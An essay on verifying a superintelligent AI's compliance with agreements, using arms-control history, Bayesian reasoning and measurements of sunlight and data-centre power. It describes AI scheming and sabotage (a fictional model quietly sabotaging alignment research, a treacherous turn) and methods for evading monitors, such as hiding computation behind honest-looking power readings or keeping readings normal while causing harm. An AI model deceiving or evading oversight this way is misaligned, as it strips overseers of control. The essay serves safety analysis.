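# Verifying that a superintelligent AI keeps its agreements with humans

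## Why a weaker party has trouble judging compliance

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical system that outperforms humans and their institutions at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers have considered whether humans could reach an agreement with such a system, giving it something it wants in return for respecting certain limits. As with treaties between states, one side would have to judge whether the other is keeping its word. Here, the *stronger party* is the AI, and the *verifier* is the humans and institutions that must judge its compliance.

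Judging whether an AI has complied is a separate problem from whether it would have any motive to comply and from what humans could do about a breach. Being able to detect a breach does not guarantee being able to respond to it, or vice versa. Nobody has yet had to verify a promise from a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from arms control, where rival states have checked on each other for more than fifty years, and from probability theory, computer science, and a small recent literature on bargaining with AI systems.

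### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Arms control specialists distinguish between monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft's essay on who should judge treaty breaches, defines *monitoring* as gathering data relevant to an obligation. *Verification* is political leaders' judgment of whether a party is meeting that obligation, and *enforcement* covers the incentives and sanctions that back up the agreement. Treaty inspectors only monitor. They may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because judging a violation may require information from well beyond the site they visited.

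Monitoring can reveal an activity without settling whether it violates an agreement. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, recount that in the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would fit the site. It eventually admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf conclude that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgment, and that every treaty carries some risk of an undetected breach.

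Certifying compliance also takes more evidence than establishing a breach. One good photograph can establish a breach, but Ifft points out that inspectors who find no breach may have missed the relevant site, come at the wrong time or interviewed the wrong people. He adds that anyone who takes this reasoning to extremes will never settle a compliance question. A verifier can realistically hope for some degree of confidence, and the practical question is how much.

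Verification can take place before anyone relies on a promise or afterwards. *Prior verification* confirms that a breach cannot happen, as when an engineer inspects a power line and finds that it cannot carry more than the agreed load. *Later verification* finds out whether a breach did happen, as when someone reads the meter. Recent work on AI treaties covers both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification mechanisms as tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways for governments to check limits on AI research, also counts mechanisms that prevent a breach, but notes that this is broader than standard usage. Both papers are about humans checking other humans. With a superintelligence,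 prior verification would require humans to be sure that the AI could not think of a way around the safeguards, and later verification would help only if humans learned of a breach while they could still act on it.

### Four asymmetries

The superpowers were rough equals, with scientists and analysts of similar ability on both sides. A human verifier facing a superintelligence would have four disadvantages.

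The stronger party knows its own acts, as any treaty partner does. American analysts, for example, had to find out where Soviet missiles were, which the Soviet general staff already knew.

A superintelligent AI computes more than the humans verifying its compliance, and giving them all the data would not close this gap. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes opacity, where humans lack the tools to see an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still be unable to follow it. Better tools may fix opacity, but they don't help with incomprehensibility.

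An AI that models its inspectors well can predict what they will check and what will satisfy them. Rost argues that such an AI could anticipate and shape the metrics humans use to assess its track record. It might even be the only party able to tell whether a metric still measures what humans care about.

*The AI may control the evidence.* Sensor readings, network logs and the software that summarises them may all pass through systems that the AI runs or can enter. Commentary's *Disinformation* (1982) raised a similar worry about arms control. It asked whether American intelligence, despite having billions of dollars' worth of collection systems, had been accepting fraudulent information and, if so, whether an arms control agreement could be verified at all. In that case, the suspected deceiver was a rival state with means comparable to America's.

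Rost's main finding is that when the overseen party is far more capable than its overseers, transparency, answerability and sanctions all weaken together, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. With a central bank, by contrast, each check makes up for weakness in the others. The bank may deliberate in private, but legislators can still see the inflation rate, question its leaders and eventually replace them.

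The paper is a conceptual analysis without experiments, and it is about a single AI with a governing mandate, which is somewhat different from a party to an agreement. Rost considers the objection that any system beyond human comprehension will inevitably fail a framework built on that comprehension, and replies that the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. This reply seems only partly convincing, since none of those institutions exceeds human comprehension. Still, Rost finds the same failures even when assuming that the AI is trying to fulfil its mandate. Rost suggests, among other remedies, confining such an AI to areas where humans can judge it by outcomes. How much the asymmetries hinder humans in judging compliance therefore depends on what the AI has promised.

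### An agreement with four terms

The following agreement is an illustration. Nobody has signed or proposed it. Its terms run from easy to hard to observe:

1. Earth keeps its full sunlight.
2. The AI's computing stays under an agreed power cap.
3. The AI does not prepare to overturn the agreement.
4. The AI does not covertly steer human opinion.

An AI that built enough solar collectors in space could shade the planet, but anyone with a light meter could notice a large loss of sunlight. The sunlight term is therefore an *observable term*, meaning the verifier can detect a breach without the stronger party's help. The power cap is less observable. Instruments can detect the electricity computers draw and the heat they give off, but the verifier has to know where to point the instruments.

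Whether an activity violates the ban on preparations depends on its purpose, and most preparations look like ordinary activity. Arms control negotiators left such a ban out of at least one important agreement, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Ifft reports that the treaty forbids states to carry out a nuclear explosion but allows them to prepare for one, and that even clear evidence of apparent preparations is not grounds for requesting an inspection. He also warns against treating "capability" as a sign of guilt, since any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. A superintelligence could probably overturn the agreement from the day it signed, so a verifier who discovered that capability would learn nothing about compliance.

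The last term is even harder to verify because humans would have to use their own judgment to detect the steering of human opinion, and a breach would alter that judgment.

### What a clean record is worth

People usually learn to trust one another through experience, and it is natural to hope that an AI could earn trust by passing check after check. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Take two possibilities: the AI is sincere, or it is strategic and waiting for its moment. After each pass,

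new odds of sincerity = old odds × (chance that a sincere party passes ÷ chance that a strategic party passes).

Suppose a sincere party passes 99% of checks and fails the other 1% because of *false alarms*, where the verifier declares a breach when there was none. A strategic party that is waiting for a chance to break the agreement behaves almost identically and passes 98%. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the party is sincere by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A verifier who starts at 50% moves to 50.3% after one pass. Ten passes multiply the odds by about 1.107, which moves the verifier to 52.5%. The table compares this check with a better one that a strategic party passes only half the time.

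| Passes in a row | Probability of sincerity if a strategic party passes 98% | Probability of sincerity if a strategic party passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50.3% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 73.4% | over 99.9% |

With the weak check, it would take about 290 passes in a row to reach 95% confidence that the other party is sincere. Because of false alarms, even a sincere party would pass that many times in a row only about 5% of the time. A single failure doubles the odds against sincerity, which cancels about 68 passes.

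These figures, if anything, overstate how much the verifier can learn. They are based on independent checks, but ten checks that share one blind spot provide little more evidence than one. They also fix the strategic party's pass rate at 98%, although that party chooses its own conduct. If it can predict the checks, it can pass exactly as often as the sincere party. The ratio is then 1, and even many passes don't help the verifier tell the two apart. Game theorists call this *pooling*, when sincere and insincere parties behave alike, as opposed to *separating*, when they behave differently enough for an observer to distinguish them.

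A clean record has some value. If the evidence is sound, ten years of full sunlight show that the AI kept the sunlight term for that long. But the record does not show how the AI will act once it would gain from a breach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for the scenario in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to win.

*Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) describes a fictional model, CoCo-Q, that wants power but knows it could not seize it. CoCo-Q usually does what its developer asks, but it occasionally and quietly sabotages research on understanding and aligning AI, where humans find the work hardest to evaluate. It never attempts a takeover, and an inspector could have given it high marks throughout. Its more capable successor, which the developer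 deploys later that year, sets off the events that end in a takeover.

### Dealkeepers and dealbreakers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill humanity, and they take the difficulty of judging compliance as a reason not to make such a bargain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of the book's online supplement, considers an AI that is still weak enough for humans to shut down. Humans offer to let it grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful.

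Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would later have neither the sense of honour nor a practical reason to keep its side of a deal. Even if the AI could bind itself, they argue, humans would not know whether it was a dealkeeper, which will honour the commitment when it comes due, or a dealbreaker, which will later judge the commitment foolish. The risk of facing a dealbreaker undermines the bargain for dealkeepers too.

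The comparison is to a used-car lot. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The salesman asks $8,000 and insists that the car runs. Buying it makes sense only if the buyer is at least 80% sure that it does. With the weak check above, a buyer who began undecided would need 137 clean results in a row to become that sure. The supplement describes a worse market, where the salesmen are smarter than the customer, deal honestly with mechanics, and offer broken cars to anyone who cannot tell the difference. Humanity is in the position of a layman in this market, so the salesmen's good reputation among mechanics does not help it.

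The obvious remedies have the same problem. The AI could supply tools for detecting its own lies, but humans could not tell whether the tools worked. It could help build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to build good ones could also leave a way around them. Even if the AI were sincere when it made the agreement, its mature form might feel no more bound by it than an adult does by a promise made at age four. It would help to be able to examine a young AI and predict how its mature form will choose. Two superintelligences might do this by reading each other's code, but the If Anyone Builds It supplement holds that humans cannot make this prediction.

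This is a strong argument against relying on an AI's character for its conduct in the far future. It is much weaker against the sunlight term, because the verifier can notice a breach without any theory of the AI's character, though it might notice too late. The point about tools also seems too broad. Anyone can confirm by multiplication that two numbers are the factors of a third, even if a liar supplied them. Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipate this objection. They say that no known theorem is both provable for an AI acting in an unknown environment and strong enough to mean that the AI will be good for everyone. They may well be right about the whole of an AI's conduct, but checking compliance with narrow terms doesn't require a theorem that strong.

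### Deals with AIs that are not yet superintelligent

Other researchers do want to make deals with misaligned AIs, systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Redwood Research's proposal focuses on early systems, those with at most about a 1% chance of having significant control of the future after advanced AI is developed. The developer would pay into a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI might demonstrate its misalignment, disclose security holes or stop sabotaging safety research.

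Humans can verify some of these goods on delivery and others only much later. They can check a reported security hole right away. Confirming that an AI has stopped sabotage is far harder, and Stastny and colleagues concede that an AI would have trouble making a credible promise not to attempt a takeover. They propose holding most of the payment in escrow while the developer keeps detailed records, then judging whether the AI complied once humans have stronger AI models that they trust and better tools for reading an AI's motives.

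The rest of this literature defers verification in the same way. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* would let payment depend on facts that only much more advanced technology could establish, such as whether an AI had done its best or had been undermining its developers. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying after humans have solved alignment and grown very rich, when checking would be extremely cheap. Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) makes payment conditional on verified compliance, but lists how to verify that as an open problem. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), a journalist's survey of the field, says that a promise not to kill us "seems impossible to verify".

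Waiting has a serious weakness, because the later investigation happens only if humans are still in charge. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* acknowledges this when it relies on better tools becoming available if humanity wins. An AI whose breach succeeds never faces the investigation. That may be tolerable with an early system that has a 1% chance of success, but with a superintelligence it removes most of the protection. The investigators would also need to be clearly more capable than the AI they were investigating. For a superintelligence, that would require another superintelligence that humans already had good reason to trust.

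The proponents mostly accept this limit. In reply to a critic, Nardo says the proposal is intended for "Claude-5 or −6, not −100 or −1000", using Anthropic's Claude models as the scale. Redwood Research says some of its reasoning also applies to more powerful AIs whose desire for resources levels off, but that reasoning covers what such AIs would accept, not how anyone would check them. The discussion beneath Nardo's proposal also points to a tradeoff in which an AI that moves freely through the world can gather its own evidence that humans mean what they promise, but is harder for humans to monitor.

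Other AIs could also check agents that are already in use. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses "scalable oversight", in which advanced AI agents evaluate whether other agents are obeying the law, and describes it as neither trivial nor risk-free. Humans who used this approach would have to judge the checker instead of the AI being checked, and a checker capable of catching a superintelligence breaking an agreement would have the same advantages over them as that superintelligence.

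## Terms whose breach can be seen from outside

Humans negotiating with a superintelligence would have some say over what it promises, so they could favour terms whose breach would show up in instrument readings.

### From an obligation to a reading

To turn a purpose such as "Earth keeps its full sunlight" into a checkable term, the parties have to pick a quantity that tracks what they want to protect, agree on its normal value (the baseline) and how far it may stray (the tolerance), and name the instrument that measures it. They also have to agree in advance which readings count as a breach.

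Treaty negotiators put a great deal of work into defining terms. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, counts 124 definitions in START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and 90 in its successor, New START. Even "missile" was hard to define, and the negotiators ended up with three classes, each with its own definition, based on how crews maintain, store and transport the missiles. Ifft adds that without an agreed baseline, later quantities of anything could be very difficult to establish.

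Talks can stall when the parties skip this step. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes negotiations in Vienna in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact exchanged troop figures but could not agree on what counted as a deployed force.

### How much shade a radiometer can detect

A term about sunlight would naturally use total solar irradiance, the power of sunlight at all wavelengths arriving at the top of the atmosphere. It averages 1,361 watts per square metre. The term would have to adjust readings to Earth's average distance from the Sun, as scientists do, because Earth's orbit is slightly elliptical and the unadjusted reading is about 7% higher in January than in July.

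The Sun's own output also varies. Kopp (2016) reports in *Magnitudes and Timescales of Total Solar Irradiance Variability* that irradiance changes by about 0.01% over a few minutes and about 0.1% over the 11-year solar cycle. In October 2003 a large group of sunspots dimmed the Sun by 0.34%, the biggest short-term drop on record.

Transits of Venus and Mercury show roughly how much sunlight an object must block for a radiometer, the instrument that measures irradiance, to detect it. Venus blocks about 0.1% of the light when it crosses the Sun's face, and Kopp calls the dip unmistakable. Mercury blocks about 0.004%, which the Sun's flicker largely hides. For shading that starts suddenly and lasts for hours, the smallest detectable loss is therefore probably a few hundredths of a percent.

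Gradual shading is harder to detect because instruments drift. *Methodology to create a new Total Solar Irradiance record* (2017) separates precision (the noise in each reading) from stability (slow drift) and accuracy (error in the absolute value). The current American radiometer, TSIS-1 on the International Space Station, is accurate to 0.01% and stable to 0.001% per year, according to *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning VI* (2026). *Irradiance Variations of the Sun and Sun-Like Stars* (2021) gives a more cautious accuracy of 0.03% for such measurements. Older records are worse. One widely used compilation shows the Sun brightening by 0.005% per year between 1986 and 1996, but others do not, and Kopp points out that they cannot all be right.

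Before blaming the AI for a drop in sunlight, the verifier also has to know how much the Sun's own output changed. Kopp cites a finding that sunspots and faculae, the bright patches that often surround them, account for 93% of the variation one satellite instrument recorded. If that is a share of the variance, the unexplained swings are about a quarter of the original size, or roughly 0.03%. A lasting loss of 0.1%, about 1.4 watts per square metre, would be two to three times the combined uncertainty of the solar model and the instrument. *Revisiting the SATIRE-S irradiance reconstruction* (2025) provides a cross-check by deriving the long-term trend from images of the Sun's surface and its magnetic field, independently of the radiometers. If the radiometers showed a decline and the reconstruction did not, something might be blocking the light.

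The AI could guarantee the level of sunlight whatever the cause of a shortfall, so the parties would not have to establish who or what was responsible. The term might define a breach as a yearly average more than 0.2% below the baseline (under about 1,358.3 watts per square metre) or a daily average more than 0.5% below it (under about 1,354.2). The solar cycle would not breach the yearly limit, and even the sunspots of 2003 would not have breached the daily one. Long-term changes in the Sun's own output are also unlikely to cause a breach, because *Re-evaluating solar irradiance reconstructions* (2026) finds no evidence of large long-term trends.

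The tolerance also has to be small compared with the harm. Kopp reports that the solar cycle's 0.1% rise warms the planet by about 0.1°C, so a lasting loss of 0.2% might cool it by a few tenths of a degree. That would matter, but it is much less cooling than it would take to make harvests fail.

Sunlight is therefore a very good subject for a term, but only the few radiometers in space can detect small losses, and an AI might tamper with them. The atmosphere varies too much for instruments on the ground to pick up changes below 0.1%. NASA's *TSIS-2* page lists the launch of the next space radiometer for 2027. Detecting larger losses would not depend on these instruments.

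### Measuring power and the computing it pays for

The sunlight term does little to limit the AI's growth. A swarm of collectors spread evenly around the Sun could dim Earth's sunlight by 0.1%, within the tolerance, while gathering more than two million times the solar energy that reaches Earth. Limiting the AI's computing requires a separate term, the power cap.

A cap on power use is simple to check at a known site. Inspectors can put a sealed meter on the supply cable, and because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, a thermal camera can provide a rough second measurement. If the cap is 100 megawatts and the meter is accurate to within 5%, an hourly average reading above 105 megawatts means the cap was breached.

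The harder task is finding sites that the AI has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing, including hidden data centres. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and twenty clusters of 5,000 chips could work together on one large training run. The paper therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves, since fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. It also warns that a superintelligence might bypass that supply chain by finding new ways to make chips.

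A power meter is also a poor measure of how much computing takes place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide behind an honest-looking electricity reading. The energy available for hidden work sets this limit:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

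On Nvidia's A100 chip, a declared operation in one common number format uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the data. An operator can save up to 1.09 picojoules per operation by choosing data that takes less energy to process. Hidden operations in a simpler format can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so the operator can run two of them for each declared operation while the total energy use still looks like that of honest work on data that takes more energy.

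The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time. Under both limits, an operator could hide at most 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 times that capacity. The upper limit falls to 0.059 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, reruns the declared work on its own hardware and can assume that the hidden work resembles AI models the team measured. Nobody has a deployable way to check the clock speed, and the assumption about hidden work seems especially unsafe with a superintelligence.

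Power meters can help reveal what kind of computing is under way. Training a large model usually alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, which produces a rhythm in power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method of finding this rhythm in simulated data. From five minutes of readings, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a verifier using that threshold continuously would get about three false alarms a day.

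Judging a whole day's readings together works better. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm every three years, the method caught at least 87% of training runs that used the best disguise the researchers found. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. But the researchers tried only eight disguises, and their method relies on detecting the rhythm of today's training, while a superintelligence might train its successors some other way.

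### Counting launchers instead of warheads

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear warheads, which are small and easy to hide. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited launchers, such as missile silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could photograph. Some missiles carried several warheads, and satellites could not show how many. SALT II, which the United States never ratified, dealt with this through a *counting rule* that did not require either side to look inside the missiles. As SIPRI explains, the parties assumed that each such missile carried the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with.

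Counting rules can also be deliberately inaccurate. START I counted a heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, no matter how many bombs it could carry. A rule also covers only what the parties agree to count. Ifft reports that the United States and Russia can count deployed missiles, launchers and warheads with high confidence, but that no treaty has limited warheads in storage.

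Verification was also difficult because some permitted aircraft looked like restricted ones. A tanker that refuels other planes in flight can closely resemble a bomber. SALT II relied on *functionally related observable differences*, visible features that show whether an aircraft can do the restricted job. The absence of bomb-bay doors would qualify, because a plane without them cannot easily drop bombs, but a painted stripe would not, because a crew could add one to a bomber overnight.

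Both ideas carry over to computing. The verifier could assume that every chip always runs at top speed in its fastest format, instead of estimating how many operations it performs. For an A100, that is 624 trillion operations per second, 32 times its speed in its slowest standard format. The AI would lose some computing that it could have used legitimately, but it would gain nothing by hiding work on a declared chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for governments in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would ban any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites, so inspectors who found a larger cluster would not need to establish what it was for.

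A slow connection between groups of chips may be the nearest equivalent to a bomber's missing bomb-bay doors. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very limited links to the outside. These groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors could examine the cables. This works only as long as training needs fast links, and researchers are already finding ways to train with less communication. A bomber without doors has no way to drop bombs, but a superintelligence might well invent a way to train over slow connections. Counting rules have the same weakness, since they depend on the verifier knowing the most each object can do.

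### Seeing a breach and proving it

Economists who study contracts distinguish between what a party can observe and what it can prove to an outsider, such as a court. A homeowner may be able to tell that a builder did careless work but have no evidence that would persuade a judge. Economists call provable facts "verifiable", a narrower meaning than the one in arms control. The distinction matters here because an agency that discovered a breach would have to convince other governments, and probably the public.

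Governments often learn things through intelligence that they cannot prove. SIPRI describes the dilemma of a government whose own intelligence differs from the other side's declared figures. Raising the discrepancy reveals how much the government knows and may compromise its sources, but keeping quiet leaves the error uncorrected and lets suspicion grow. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty third parties have in verifying national intelligence as one of its drawbacks.

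A breach of the sunlight term would be relatively easy to demonstrate, because any country with a radiometer in space can repeat the measurement. For the power cap, the strength of the evidence would depend on its source. A reading from a meter that several governments sealed together is good evidence, whereas an informant's report of a hidden data centre may persuade nobody. A register of AI chips could help. Under New START, every long-range missile and heavy bomber has its own serial number, which inspectors can read and record, and chips could be tracked the same way. An unregistered chip could then be shown to other governments as physical evidence.

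Being able to prove a breach probably matters more with a superintelligence than with a rival state, because the AI would be better at explaining away ambiguous evidence. A numerical limit gives it less to argue about than a term like "no hostile preparations".

### Exchanging small amounts at a time

A cautious buyer would pay an AI less for something that takes years to check, such as an end to sabotage, than for something humans can check on delivery, such as a report of a security flaw. If a service is worth $10 million and the buyer is 30% confident of getting it, paying more than $3 million up front makes no sense.

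When humans can check goods immediately, the parties can limit the risk by trading in stages. Suppose an AI offers 100 security flaws for $100 million and delivers them one at a time for $1 million each. If humans test each flaw before paying for it, they never risk more than the cost of one test. If they pay first each time, they can lose at most $1 million. The power cap could also rise in stages, perhaps by 10 megawatts after each successful inspection.

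States already disarm in steps that can be checked from outside. Ifft describes reductions that follow an agreed schedule and detailed procedures for destroying each type of weapon. Satellites can confirm that a party has blown up a silo or cut up a bomber. Scher and colleagues propose an AI agreement that would also be introduced in stages.

Staging helps much less when verification is slow. If humans pay monthly for something that takes two years to check, they make 24 payments before they can confirm the first delivery. Testing each delivery also does not show what the AI held back. All 100 security flaws it reports may be real, and it may still have kept the most dangerous one to itself.

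Some goods, such as an AI refraining from a takeover, cannot be delivered in stages. Success in early stages is also no better a guide than any other clean record to what the AI will do when more is at stake. Staging limits the loss from a single step, and each step has to be small enough that losing it would be tolerable.

### When the reading stays normal

The AI could keep a measured quantity within its limits while destroying what those limits were meant to protect. Total irradiance combines all wavelengths, so an AI could filter out the visible light that plants need and replace that energy with infrared. It could also scatter particles in the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight below the satellites that measure it. In both cases, the radiometer would still read 1,361 watts per square metre while crops failed.

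Humans could close these gaps by measuring each part of the spectrum and adding sensors on the ground. But they would have to think of each gap first, and a superintelligence would probably find some they had missed. They could instead measure something closer to what they care about, such as the size of harvests. This would catch many more kinds of harm, but bad weather and crop disease would cause false alarms.

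A fixed power cap would limit an AI's abilities less each year, even without cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify* cites estimates that each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third. Together, these would make each watt about 4.8 times as useful after one year and about 2,500 times as useful after five. To hold the AI's abilities steady, a cap of 100 megawatts would have to fall by then to about 40 kilowatts, roughly what 33 H100s draw today. Hiding a computer that small would be easy. These estimates describe progress led by human researchers, and a superintelligence would probably improve its own efficiency faster.

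Baker and colleagues point out that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify* says it is probably futile to try now to design verification methods that would withstand superintelligence.

Other breaches give no outward sign until late. Ifft recalls that the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production became known through a leak that killed people nearby. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programmes essentially only because the first Gulf War gave them access to the sites. The ban on preparing to overturn the agreement has the same problem.

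Measuring sunlight at Earth might reveal a breach too late. An AI could build its collectors far from the line between Earth and the Sun, or keep them edge-on, and the radiometers would detect no dimming until it moved or turned them to block sunlight. By then, it might already control far more energy than humanity does. The parties could reduce this risk by also limiting the number of large structures inside Earth's orbit, much as SALT limited launchers. Telescopes might then reveal a breach before any shade reached Earth. The amount of warning would depend on how quickly the AI could build.

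## Detecting a breach in time to respond

A warning is only useful if it leaves humans enough time to act. In the 1970s American officials used this test to decide whether they could verify an arms control treaty well enough to sign it, and later administrations kept the idea but changed its name.

### From adequate to effective verification

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to American negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law. As SIPRI's *The politics of verification* explains, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any militarily significant cheating in time for the United States to respond effectively. They accepted that smaller breaches might escape notice. Harold Brown, Carter's defence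 secretary, argued that this left the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to hide would bring no military advantage and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time.

Brown's argument worked because both sides already had enormous arsenals, so a few hidden missiles would change little. The margin for undetected cheating could be wide. SIPRI describes a proposal to ban the production of bomb material, under which verification would be adequate if it could detect secret production exceeding 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. Production of 1% a year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons, could then go unnoticed. Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

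Some critics wanted proof that there was no hidden cheating, which no amount of evidence can provide. One senator compared accepting less to a husband being only "adequately faithful" to his wife, and Brown replied that whether this was acceptable would depend on the alternative.

The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which SIPRI interprets as a demand for positive evidence of compliance. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave the usual definition of "effective" at Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 ban on American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He said the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Hafemeister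 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Secretary of State James Baker later added that verifiers should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations.

Nitze's definition is close to the one from the 1970s, but mainly adds a final part specifying what an effective response has to achieve. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he testified that no verification system could rule out missiles hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union, but that without flight tests the Soviets would trust such missiles less and less. The United States did miss some. According to Hafemeister, it learned only in early 1990 that three Eastern European countries had Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type that the Soviet Union was supposed to have eliminated by November 1989. East Germany revealed this by announcing that it was destroying its share.

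People also disagreed about which breaches were significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists the Krasnoyarsk radar among the most serious of the militarily significant Soviet violations. Hafemeister agrees that the radar was a clear violation but says it would not have given the Soviet Union a meaningful ability to shoot down American missiles. Humans making an agreement with an AI would do well to settle which breaches would be significant before any occur.

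### Adding up the delays

Nitze's standard amounts to a condition on time:

detection time + attribution time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

*Detection time* runs from the start of a breach until the verifier knows about it. Attribution means establishing who was responsible and gathering enough evidence to persuade the people who must act. They then have to choose a response and carry it out. *Breakout time* runs from the start of the breach until no response can undo the gain.

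Suppose a breach becomes irreversible after 12 months, and that attributing it takes two months, deciding how to respond takes three, and carrying out the response takes four. The verifier then has to detect the breach within three months. If the breach instead became irreversible after eight months, even instant detection would come too late, because the other steps take nine months.

Attribution can also be wrong. Hafemeister, who worked on nuclear testing at the State Department in 1987, recalls that six parts of the American government split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit on underground nuclear tests. They disagreed about how to allow for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites when estimating the size of an explosion. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. The United States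 dropped the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988. Although seismographs could record the explosions, correcting the false alarm took three years.

The condition also depends on having a useful response. In the Foreign Service Journal (2009), one of three tests for an effectively verifiable agreement is that governments have remedies they can apply soon enough to reverse the damage.

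### How nuclear inspectors set deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It applies a version of the timing condition in three steps.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first decides how much nuclear material matters. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

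The agency then estimates the *conversion time*, the time a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the country already has all the necessary facilities, has tested its methods and has built the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

Finally, the agency sets a *timeliness goal*, the target time for detecting a diversion, which determines how often inspectors visit. The standard goals, shown here beside the conversion times, are from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

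| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals may be longer for a country where the agency has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. An advisory group proposed the original numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

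Cochran considers 7 to 10 days a realistic conversion time for metal. By his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the agency allows a month for detection, since a country could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before that deadline. Even if the agency detected a breach within ten days, its staff would still have to report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to the United Nations Security Council, before diplomatic pressure could begin. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries keep actual inspections less frequent than the goals require.

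The quantities may also be too large. Cochran and his colleagues argue for cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would need to inspect about twice as often. It is already short of money, so its budget influences how small a quantity it can afford to treat as significant.

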